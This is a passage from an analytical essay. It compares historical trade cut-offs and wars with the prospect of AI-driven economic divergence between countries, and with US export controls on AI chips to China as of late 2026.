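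German leaders had economic fears of their own. Chamberlain's campaign for tariffs threatened to close the British Empire to German goods, American and Russian tariffs were already high, and a favourable commercial treaty with Russia was due to expire in 1917. Copeland counts these fears among the causes of the war, but Chamberlain's side had lost, and German exports more than doubled between 1900 and 1913. The best-known German plan for a customs union in central Europe dates from September 1914, after the war had begun, so it is better evidence of Germany's war aims than of its reasons for fighting.

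The fear of Russia is better documented. Russia was enlarging its army by about two-fifths and was due to finish in 1917. French loans were paying for railways that would carry Russian troops to the German border much faster. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France before Russia was ready. The chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and had better come soon. In the spring of 1914 he told the foreign minister that Russia would finish arming in two or three years.

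This is the declining state's motive for preventive war, with a deadline for acting on it. Suppose Germany's chance of winning was going to fall from 60 to 40 percent over three years. By Powell's rule, patient leaders would fight only if they expected war to destroy less than about 6 percent of what was at stake. Expecting so little destruction seems absurd after four years of trench warfare, but less so for men who hoped to defeat France in six weeks.

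Russia's economic growth helped pay for its army, so economic displacement was part of the background to the war. Competition for markets was not, since Russia sold Germany grain, bought German machinery and was hardly a commercial rival. Historians still disagree about whether German leaders wanted a war in July 1914 or only accepted the risk of one. On either view, military fear did far more than trade competition to cause the war.

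### Lancashire without American cotton

The American Civil War cut Britain off from Southern cotton, the main raw material of its largest export industry. Southern politicians expected the shortage to win them British support. Senator James Hammond of South Carolina had predicted in 1858 that England would collapse if it went three years without Southern cotton. In 1861 planters and merchants held back much of their crop to force Britain to recognise the Confederacy, while the Union navy blockaded Southern ports. The South was at least as responsible as the North for the shortage in the first year, though McDonald describes it as a Northern embargo that tempted Britain to intervene.

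Britain's cotton imports fell from about 1,390 million pounds in weight in 1860 to about 520 million in 1862. American deliveries fell from about 1,100 million pounds to less than 15 million. The price of cotton rose from roughly 8 pence a pound to more than 24 pence by 1864. In November 1862 about 247,000 of the 534,000 workers in the cotton districts had no work and another 166,000 were on short time, which left fewer than one in four with a full week's work. By December nearly half a million people were living on poor relief or charity.

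That same November, the British cabinet rejected a French proposal that the European powers press both sides to accept an armistice. Palmerston and his foreign secretary had been considering mediation since the summer. They drew back after the Confederate army retreated from Maryland, because they did not want to back a side that might lose.

Britain could wait partly because the shortage began slowly. The last American crop before the war had been enormous, and mills had been making more cloth than they could sell, especially in India. The economic historian Eugene Brady argued in 1963 that this glut caused much of the early unemployment. If he is right, even the figures for 1862 overstate the effect of the cotton shortage.

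India increased its cotton shipments to Britain from about 200 million pounds in 1860 to about 500 million in 1864, and Egypt and Brazil also sent more. Indian cotton was dirtier and had shorter fibres, so mills had to adjust their machines to spin it. Even so, by 1864 total imports had recovered to nearly two-thirds of their 1860 level. Makers of woollens and linens gained customers, and merchants who had cotton in store made fortunes. People in Lancashire were desperate, but the British state could endure the shortage because its navy, food supply and tax revenue did not depend on cotton.

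The Royal Navy was strong enough to break the blockade, so force might well have worked in that narrow sense. But Britain would then have been at war with the Union, with Canada open to invasion, its merchant ships exposed to raiders and its imports of Northern wheat at risk. It could also expect the shortage to end when the Civil War did.

Britain and the Union did come close to war in late 1861, after a Union warship stopped a British mail steamer, the *Trent*, and took off two Confederate envoys. Britain sent about 11,000 troops to Canada, and the Union released the men. As in 1652, stopping a ship by force was more dangerous than a much larger commercial loss.

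### The oil embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the United States began flying supplies to the Israeli army. On 17 October the Arab oil producers agreed to cut output by 5 percent a month, and some started with 10 percent, according to the Department of Defense's *Rising Interests in the Persian Gulf*. Three days later Saudi Arabia stopped all oil shipments to the United States, after President Richard Nixon proposed $2.2 billion in military aid for Israel. Other Arab producers that had not yet done so followed, and they also embargoed the Netherlands, Portugal and South Africa.

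A few days before the cuts, the American official Stoessel (1973) wrote *Actions in the Event of an Arab Oil Embargo* to tell Kissinger what a complete Arab cut-off would do. Western Europe got two-thirds of its oil from Arab countries, Japan half and the United States almost 10 percent. Producers elsewhere could replace no more than half a million of the 15 million barrels a day that the three would lose. Western Europe had stocks for up to two and a half months and Japan for about one, with up to another month's supply at sea. Stoessel expected serious damage to European economies after about three months, and to Japan's sooner.

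The actual embargo was much milder, especially for the United States. It cut off 13 percent of American oil imports, according to HeraldNet's *U.S. considered seizing Mideast oil fields*. Imports met 37 percent of American consumption in 1974, so the loss was about 5 percent of the oil Americans used. (Stoessel's higher figure included fuel that other countries refined from Arab crude.) The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (1975) calculated that the country could cover such a shortage by saving a million barrels a day through measures such as car pools and a ban on Sunday driving. Some embargoed oil also still reached the United States. Some tankers sailed straight from the Gulf to American ports with false papers, while others took roundabout routes with the full knowledge of Arab governments. Stoessel had foreseen that a boycott of one country would fail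 because oil is hard to trace.

The United States had also prepared for a worse shortage. The White House's *Emergency Oil Contingency Action Plan* (1973), dated two days before the cuts, was designed to make up for the loss of all Arab oil, including products that other countries refined from it. Higher prices did more harm than the lost supply. Oil prices quadrupled, and every importer paid more, whether or not it was under embargo.

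American officials talked about seizing oilfields all the same. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, favoured landing marines in Abu Dhabi, although on 29 October he put the chance of occupying Arab states at "maybe 10%" if diplomacy failed. When the White House chief of staff told Kissinger on 27 October that Schlesinger was talking about sending troops to get oil, Kissinger called Schlesinger insane. But in early November, according to the Pentagon's history, Kissinger himself suggested working out "a plan for grabbing some Middle East oil". Several weeks later he asked whether the United States could overthrow a sheikh to show that it could.

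Schlesinger's reasons had little to do with survival. He told the Dutch foreign minister that the United States was "not concerned about supply of oil" but would not tolerate blackmail, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. He complained to Lord Cromer, the British ambassador, that Europe had given in to "Arab bullying". He seems to have minded most that weaker countries were successfully coercing stronger ones and would do it again.

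Cromer's report worried London. In December 1973 British intelligence called the seizure of oilfields "the possibility uppermost in American thinking" (CBS News, *Did Nixon Plot Mideast Invasion?*). The targets would be in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Abu Dhabi, although the document described an airborne attack only as a "last resort" (Alvarez 2004, *The New York Times*). These papers record an ally's fears and rest partly on what Schlesinger told British officials, so they are not independent evidence that an invasion was likely.

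American records suggest that the planning had not gone far. In January 1974 Schlesinger described his own contingency plan to Kissinger as "piss-poor", and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they had no firm plans yet. The permanent American force in the Gulf was a command ship and two destroyers. The navy sent aircraft carriers to the Arabian Sea, mainly to display strength.

Kissinger later gave two accounts. In his memoirs he insisted that his public warnings had not been empty and that he had ordered studies of countermeasures. But in January 1975, in Business Week's *Kissinger on Oil, Food, and Trade*, he dismissed military action during the embargo as "a chimerical idea" and asked whether anyone could imagine it in the middle of the Watergate scandal. He had reason to sound tough in his memoirs and prudent in 1975. Officials certainly discussed seizing oilfields and ordered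 studies of how to respond, but there is no sign that anyone ordered preparations for an invasion.

Congress later asked whether seizing oilfields could work. The Congressional Research Service replied that American forces would have to capture the installations intact, hold them for weeks, months or even years, repair and run them without their owners' help, and protect the tankers carrying the oil home. This would tie down two to four divisions. Skilled saboteurs could wreck the wells before the troops arrived, and the Soviet Union might intervene. The study concluded that the costs and risks would be high and the prospects poor, even against an airtight embargo. It added that going to war would be awkward for a country that had condemned Japan for using force against embargoes before Pearl Harbor.

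The same study found that even a full embargo by OPEC, the wider oil producers' cartel, would not threaten American survival, whereas a serious embargo would quickly strangle Western Europe and Japan. The countries in most danger had no realistic way to seize the oil and made concessions instead. In November the European Community and Japan called for Israel to withdraw from occupied territory, and in December the Arab producers relaxed the cuts for most of Europe and Japan. The 1973 crisis is a weak test of whether strangulation leads to war, because no state was both in mortal danger and strong enough to attack.

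The embargo ended in March 1974, after Kissinger negotiated a disengagement between Israeli and Egyptian forces and was close to arranging one between Israel and Syria. The Saudi foreign minister had told the American ambassador the previous November that the producers could lift the embargo once there was real movement towards peace. The United States also wanted a settlement, so it could meet much of the demand without abandoning its own policy.

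The threat of force outlasted the embargo. American officials went on making contingency plans, according to Willner's *The 1975 congressional feasibility study on "Oil fields as military objectives"*. Akins, the ambassador to Saudi Arabia, reported in *War for Oil* that many Saudis thought the American government had inspired magazine articles about an invasion. Officials could evidently describe a loss of oil as a threat to national security long before it endangered the state. In January 1975 the treasury secretary, William Simon, told Congress that any sudden loss of more than a million barrels a day would "clearly threaten to impair our national security" (JTA's *Simon May Be Writing Scenario for Kissinger's View on Force*). That was about 6 percent of American consumption, and roughly what the government believed it could save quickly.

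### Why waiting was bearable

In both cut-offs, stocks delayed the worst of the shortage. Importers then found other sources or used less, and they had reason to expect the shortage would end.

Oil stocks alone cannot explain why Japan went to war in 1941 but not in 1973. It had well over a year's supply in 1941 and only about a month's in 1973, when it still imported nearly all its oil. In 1973, however, it had no fleet with which to seize an oilfield, and it relied on the United States for its defence. It could also get better treatment by changing its policy towards Israel, whereas in 1941 the Americans had asked it to give up China.

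The table applies the four questions to the losses that might have led to war. For the two rivalries, the entries refer to the country that was losing trade.

| | England, 1652 | Britain, 1914 | Britain, 1861–65 | Oil importers, 1973–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Carrying trade to the Dutch | Sales to German firms | American cotton | Arab oil |
| Imposed? | No | Mostly not, apart from German tariffs | Yes, by both sides in the Civil War | Yes |
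| Vital? | Partly: the navy drew on merchant ships and sailors | No | To Lancashire, but not to the state | Yes for Europe and Japan, though they lost only part of it; no for the United States |
| Faster than adaptation? | Partly: Dutch competition grew quickly after 1648 | No | Yes, for about two years | Yes for Europe and Japan; mostly not for the United States |
| Could war undo it? | Partly, by capturing ships | No | Perhaps, but only by fighting the Union | Doubtful for the United States; no for the others |

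The answers for 1914 are what one would expect from a peaceful rivalry, yet Britain and Germany fought. The questions measure economic loss, so they cannot detect a war that starts because of an army's timetable. The answers for 1652 are mixed, but they would be different for the Dutch, who were losing ships to a foreign government's forces.

### When a cut-off might lead to war

Of these cases, only Japan in 1941 faced a cut-off of something its armed forces could not do without, expected its stocks to run out before it could replace the supply, and saw a target it might capture. Britain in the 1860s had the naval strength but was not losing anything the state needed to survive. Europe and Japan in 1973 were losing something vital but had no useful military option.

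The cases suggest that it also matters how much the victim would have to concede to end the cut-off, which the four questions leave out. A state might not fight over the loss of a vital supply if a diplomatic statement would restore it, but might choose a desperate war if it had to give up an empire. How large the concession seems depends partly on the victim's own view of it, as it did for Tojo. It also depends on whether leaders believe that one concession will be enough, which brings back the commitment problem.

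Three cut-offs can't establish much. One of them led to war, which even in a random sample would be consistent with a true rate of war anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent. These three aren't a random sample, since they are famous and suit the comparison. Fordham, in McAllister and colleagues, uses the statistical term "sampling on the dependent variable" for studying only cases in which the event happened. Including cut-offs that ended peacefully avoids that mistake, but which ones to include is still a matter of judgment.

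Only one of these cut-offs ended in war, so anything peculiar to Japan in 1941 could be the real cause. Japan's armed forces dominated its government, it was already fighting in China, and its German ally seemed to be winning in Europe. In 1973, by contrast, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and might have defended the oilfields. The cases are enough to reject the claims that every cut-off leads to war and that commercial rivals never fight. Showing that the proposed conditions matter would require several more cut-offs that met all of them, including any in which the victim did not attack.

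## How far a rival's AI-driven growth could displace an economy

In the rivalries described so far, one economy pulled away from another slowly. The United States took 43 years to go from equality with Britain to 2.3 times its output. Some people who build AI expect growth fast enough to open a gap that large in less than a decade. Many economists expect much slower growth, and it is unclear whether one country could keep the gains to itself.

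The table shows how many times larger the leader's economy becomes if two economies start equal and the leader's then grows faster every year.

| Leader's growth advantage | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 percent a year | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 26 percent a year | 3.2 | 10 | about 100 |

Even in the bottom row, the follower could be growing richer the whole time.

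### Three ways AI could speed up growth

The first way AI could speed up growth is by replacing labour. An economy can build machines quickly, but its workforce grows slowly, so a shortage of workers usually limits growth. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, could remove that limit. If an AI agent could do any job, a country with 100 workers and 100 equally productive agents would have the labour of 200 people. Agents might also do more than people, since one that ran around the clock would work 4.2 times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week.

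AI could also speed up research on AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. They describe each link in the process by its elasticity, which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent. Let *a* be the direct effect of better algorithms on the discovery of further improvements, *b* their effect on what AI can do, and *c* the effect of more capable AI on discovery. Progress accelerates by itself if

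*a* + *bc* > 1

Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.6. The total is 0.9, so progress still slows despite AI's help with research, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. If *c* rose to 1, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that growth could then be faster than exponential, but that nobody knows when frictions would set in.

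The third way is through investment. A country that earns more from AI can buy more chips, data centres and power stations, which let it use more AI and earn more again.

All three could make both countries grow faster without opening a gap between them. A gap will last only if the leader has something the follower cannot copy or buy quickly enough.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

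In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow. A decisive economic advantage is an AI-driven lead that reinforces itself until the follower cannot restore the balance. Sytsma adds that such a lead would not by itself allow one country to coerce another.

The model follows the gaps between two economies in technology (*x*), deployment (*z*) and hardware (*h*). Technology is how good a country's AI is, and deployment is how much of its work AI does. The leader begins with an advantage in all three, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. After that, the yearly changes are roughly

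- technology gap: λ<sub>x</sub>*x* + β*z*
- deployment gap: ρ*x* + λ<sub>z</sub>*z*, less a penalty if deployment has outrun hardware
- hardware gap: μ*y* + λ<sub>h</sub>*h*

where *y* is the gap in income per head. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means equality and 4.6 means that the leader has a hundred times as much.

The three λ terms measure how each gap affects its own growth. If a λ is negative, the follower catches up; a value of −0.14 would close half the gap in about five years. If λ<sub>x</sub> is positive, a technological lead widens because better AI helps build better AI. The other terms link the gaps to one another: AI improves with use (β), better AI leads to wider use (ρ), and extra income pays for hardware (μ).

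A lead can therefore grow even if the follower is good at copying technology. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if βρ is greater than λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>. Suppose λ<sub>x</sub> is −0.15 and λ<sub>z</sub> is −0.2, which makes their product 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and the lead slowly grows. When hardware is scarce, the lead can still grow if the leader's extra income buys enough additional hardware.

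Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, with most values drawn at random from wide ranges. Depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds, the lead fades in 20 to 24 percent of them, and in 39 to 62 percent the leader's income per head reaches a hundred times the follower's by year 20. At that point, if the two had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output on it every year.

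In the remaining runs the lead is still growing after 20 years, but the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's, the same gap that a growth advantage of 1.3 percent a year would produce. Sytsma counts these runs as decisive advantages because the equations imply that the gap will keep growing, but a government in this position might notice nothing unusual for decades.

Self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λ<sub>x</sub>) is present in 96 percent of the runs that reach a hundredfold gap. These take about ten years on average to get there. Of the 82 runs that reach the gap without it, 80 depend on reinvestment in hardware and two on the loop between use and improvement.

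### What late intervention achieves

Sytsma reran the hundredfold cases with the follower intervening once the leader was five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and obstructs its supply chains. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of third countries. The table shows how often each policy prevents a hundredfold gap by year 20, and the average delay when it does not.

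| | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% prevented, 0.4 years' delay | 30% prevented, 2.6 years' delay |
| Medium denial | 6% prevented, 0.9 years' delay | 68% prevented, 4.9 years' delay |
| Strong denial | 12% prevented, 1.3 years' delay | 93% prevented, 6.9 years' delay |
| Strong containment | 1% prevented, 0.1 years' delay | 19% prevented, 1.3 years' delay |

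The contrast between the columns depends partly on how strong Sytsma made the policies. Medium denial lowers λ<sub>x</sub> by 0.04 and strong denial by 0.06, while the positive values of λ<sub>x</sub> in the simulations average about 0.25. Reductions that small could rarely stop self-reinforcing progress. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 runs.

The model assumes that the follower can carry out these policies at no cost to itself. A country with a fifth of its rival's income per head might control a vital part of the chip supply chain, but its rival would more likely have other suppliers. Strong denial that began before the gap reached fivefold would prevent about a quarter of the hundredfold outcomes, even with self-reinforcing progress. A follower that believed this would want to act early, when it had the least evidence that the lead would last.

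### Why these shares are not probabilities

The simulations draw λ<sub>x</sub> evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about that share of the runs have self-reinforcing progress built in from the start. Under Sytsma's stability conditions, all of those runs diverge, because the other values cannot vary enough to prevent it. Most of the divergence therefore follows from the choice of range.

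About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>, meaning that progress was self-reinforcing. Of these, 1,942, or roughly 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Among the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, which is between 5 and 6 percent. If self-reinforcing progress had a 10 percent chance of happening and the rest of the model stayed the same, the chance of a hundredfold gap would be about 13 percent. If it had a 90 percent chance, the chance of a hundredfold gap would be about 70 percent.

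The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and supposes that automated research would make this four times as fast. He then assumes that half of the improvement matters to the wider economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the resulting advantage. These assumptions give a constant speed at which the leader would pull away, but the model multiplies λ<sub>x</sub> by the existing gap, so the leader pulls away faster and faster.

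With λ<sub>x</sub> at 0.25, and ignoring the other links, a 65 percent lead in technology would grow in 20 years to a ratio of about 10<sup>32</sup>. Sytsma acknowledges that the linear equations are only an approximation, and that the gap would eventually level off if followers caught up faster when they were further behind. The hundredfold runs are therefore evidence that a lead could keep growing under certain conditions, but weak evidence of how large it would become.

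The ranges for β and ρ also favour divergence. Sytsma has no historical evidence for either and draws both from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. The two catch-up rates, λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>z</sub>, produce at most 0.108. Without hardware shortages, the lead would therefore grow in most runs even when the follower was good at copying technology. Sytsma says that the results are not forecasts and that he chose wide ranges to explore what could happen.

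### What the model leaves out

Trade is probably the most important omission. If the leader sold cheap AI services abroad, the follower could grow richer by using technology it had not invented, though it might then have less reason to develop its own. Alliances are missing too, so the follower cannot pool its hardware and markets with other countries, and it cannot use force.

The main version of the model also assumes that AI can do every job. If AI designs a building in seconds but people still have to lay the bricks, construction speeds up only as much as bricklaying does. HeadTopics' *Economistas revisan proyecciones de crecimiento por inteligencia artificial*, a report on a November 2026 conference at Brown University, uses this example. It also claims that most economists who study the subject now take the possibility of explosive growth seriously, but this is a secondhand summary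 of one event. Sytsma shows in an appendix that a decisive advantage remains possible when AI is an imperfect substitute for people, but that its timing and size would change.

Some other factors that the model omits could help the leader. The leader might attract skilled immigrants, or its firms might dominate world markets and charge high prices. But the model also omits domestic politics, and workers who lost their jobs might demand limits on AI. It also assumes that AI does what its operators intend.

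Finally, the model compares income per head, while military power depends more on a country's total output. China has about four times as many people as the United States. If the United States became a hundred times as rich per person as China, its economy would be about 25 times the size of China's.

### How much growth economists expect

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) quote Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that AI could raise growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that suggests 30 percent or more. Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

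*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, describes three possible paths for the American economy to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

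The table shows the effect of each growth rate if the leader kept it up for 20 years while the follower grew at 2 percent a year with no benefit from AI.

| Leader's growth | Leader's size relative to the follower after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 2.5 percent (Korinek and colleagues' modest path) | 1.1 |
| 4 to 5 percent (Moll and Imas) | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| 15 percent (Korinek and colleagues' extreme path) | 11 |
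| 30 percent (Aschenbrenner) | about 130 |

Only Aschenbrenner's figure leads to a hundredfold gap. Even an elevenfold gap would require the follower to gain nothing while the leader grew for two decades at a rate that Moll and Imas consider extremely unlikely.

Some of the disagreement comes from the numbers that economists put into their models. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two 2024 papers that used the same formula. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by less than a tenth of a percentage point for a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's central estimate was about 0.7 points. Both papers essentially multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would take on by how much cheaper it would make that work. For example, if AI took on 5 percent of the work and made it 15 percent cheaper, productivity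 would rise by about 0.75 percent in total. If it took on 20 percent and made it 35 percent cheaper, productivity would rise by 7 percent.

### What the economy had shown by late 2026

American output per hour rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). If AI had caused all of that improvement and no other country shared it, the American economy would gain about 15 percent on its rivals in 20 years.

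Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff paper for the Federal Reserve, find that AI has had a small effect on US productivity so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. They find a larger effect on investment, because spending on data centres has risen sharply. That spending raises output during construction, whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive.

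Banks forecast that the American economy will grow 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, slightly less than in 2026, partly because AI investment may grow more slowly (The Business Times, *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*, 2026). These forecasts cover only one year, so they don't rule out much faster growth in the 2030s.

Many firms have adopted AI without using it intensively. In a Census Bureau survey, the share of American businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026 (Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*). Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees were using it, up from about 30 percent in February. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so comparisons with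 earlier years exaggerate the growth.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent on average over the next three years, or about half a percent a year. Goldman Sachs looked at small businesses that had been through its training programme, which are not typical of small businesses in general. It found that 86 percent used AI, but only 15 percent had fully built it into their core operations (The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026)).

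Research on AI may be changing faster than the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. They estimate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each one-point rise in the score made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at about 9 percent per point, a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on AI engineers' reports of how much faster they work. They see evidence that the gain is growing. They want AI companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces, which would be a more direct measure.

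A gain above 15 percent would not establish that λ<sub>x</sub> was positive, because the threshold concerns how fast AI improves and λ<sub>x</sub> concerns the gap between two countries. AI could improve faster and faster while the gap closed, if the follower learned of each advance soon enough.

### How quickly AI spreads between countries

AI capabilities tend to become cheaper to copy once somebody has demonstrated them, because hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, treats this as a problem for governments trying to keep dangerous AI from untrustworthy groups, but it helps a country that is trying to catch up.

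Open models, which anyone can download and run, are the easiest way for a follower to catch up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The lag may have changed since, and test scores can make a copy look better than it is. Still, the fastest catch-up in Sytsma's simulations takes more than two years to close half of a technological gap, which seems slow if a follower can download a model close to the leader's best within months.

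Companies have adopted AI more slowly in some countries than in others. BNP Paribas Fortis, a Belgian bank, says that Europe is behind the United States in both using and producing AI, and expects AI to add 0.2 percent to European growth in 2026 and 0.3 percent in 2027 (The Brussels Times' *Europe has the potential to capitalise on AI, says BNP*). Canadian firms are also adopting AI more slowly than American ones. A country that makes AI equipment gains from the investment at once, while a country that imports it has to wait for its firms to become more productive. Because Canada imports 75 percent of the equipment, economists at the Royal Bank of Canada do not expect AI investment to lift Canadian growth as it has American growth (Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada’s GDP*).

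These differences are far below 10 percent a year. But Europe and Canada are American allies that can buy American chips and AI services, so their experience may not apply to a rival facing restrictions on both. Such a rival could copy an open model almost immediately but still lack the hardware to run it across its economy. In Sytsma's terms, it would have nearly closed the technology gap while falling further behind in deployment.

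## Are controls on AI chips like the oil embargo of 1941?

Several people see a parallel between Japan without oil and a country that can download open AI models but cannot buy the hardware to run them. In October 2023, shortly before the United States tightened its year-old limits on selling AI chips to China, the investor Ray Dalio warned an audience in Connecticut that "chips is like oil back then" (Pringle, 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden's chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil*). He also said that neither country wanted a war.

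Copeland had drawn the comparison in August 2022, before those limits existed. He wrote that China's hopes of catching up with the United States depended on chips made in Taiwan, just as Japan's position had depended on oil that the Americans and British controlled. He worried that if Chinese leaders suspected Washington meant to cut off their supply, they might decide to take the island at once.

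The United States has since restricted many of those chips, and China has not gone to war. This counts against the idea that any serious restriction would provoke an attack, but the restrictions have never been as complete as those Japan faced.

### What China could buy by late 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. It revised the rules a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

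The United States later loosened its limits on finished chips. In January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the Bureau stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips and began to judge each application separately. The change mattered most for Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chips. Washington never allowed sales of Blackwell, the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. A supplier's sales to China could not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States, and some chips faced a 25 percent tariff on the way to China (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

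In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the three months to 25 October, but announced in November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. By then about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

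While Beijing was keeping out chips that Washington had agreed to sell, Washington was restricting Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. These companies had been renting time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which let them use the chips without importing any. On 16 November the Bureau began to require licences for chips that would serve Chinese companies in this way, and for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that data centres that already had Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain approval. The Bureau exempted software that recommends products and posts on shopping sites and social media.

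### How China has responded

In December 2024, after President Joe Biden widened the chip restrictions, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. It put controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025, as President Donald Trump raised tariffs, and extended the controls in October. These measures helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

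Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in late October 2025, and China suspended the minerals ban for a year. It has since extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. But China still requires exporters to have licences and prohibits sales to the American military (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). Rare-earth shipments remain far below their earlier level, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

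NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* describes an unwritten bargain in which China kept minerals flowing and the United States held off on new technology restrictions. The November rule strained that bargain. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). A week later, China still extended its suspension of mineral export controls.

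Xi had used harsher language in March 2023, when he accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. At his summit with Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, he said the two governments should manage disputes constructively to keep them from escalating. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, said the summit would not alter America's choice to compete strategically with China (NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). In Copeland's theory, such pessimism is dangerous. So far, however, Beijing has bargained, threatened to withhold minerals and promoted its own chips.

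### Oil and chips compared

| | Oil for Japan, 1941 | AI chips for China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply lost | Nearly all imports, which had met about 90 percent of needs | The newest American chips, and perhaps much rented computing |
| Existing stock | Each barrel burns once | Chips keep working for years |
| Substitutes | Too little synthetic oil, too late | Chinese chips are weaker but already on sale |
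| Armed forces | The fleet would stop | Existing weapons still work, but military AI may fall behind |
| Daily life | Severe austerity | Little change |
| Ways round the controls | Very few | Smuggling and rented computing |
| Power to retaliate | Little, short of war | Control of important minerals |
| Would conquest restore supply? | Yes, until Japan lost the sea lanes | Probably not |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated before the November rule that rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. If American officials stopped both and nothing replaced them, China would lose about two-fifths of its expected computing. If that computing would otherwise double every year, the loss would amount to a delay of about nine months. The estimate leaves out whatever China had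 already lost to the earlier controls.

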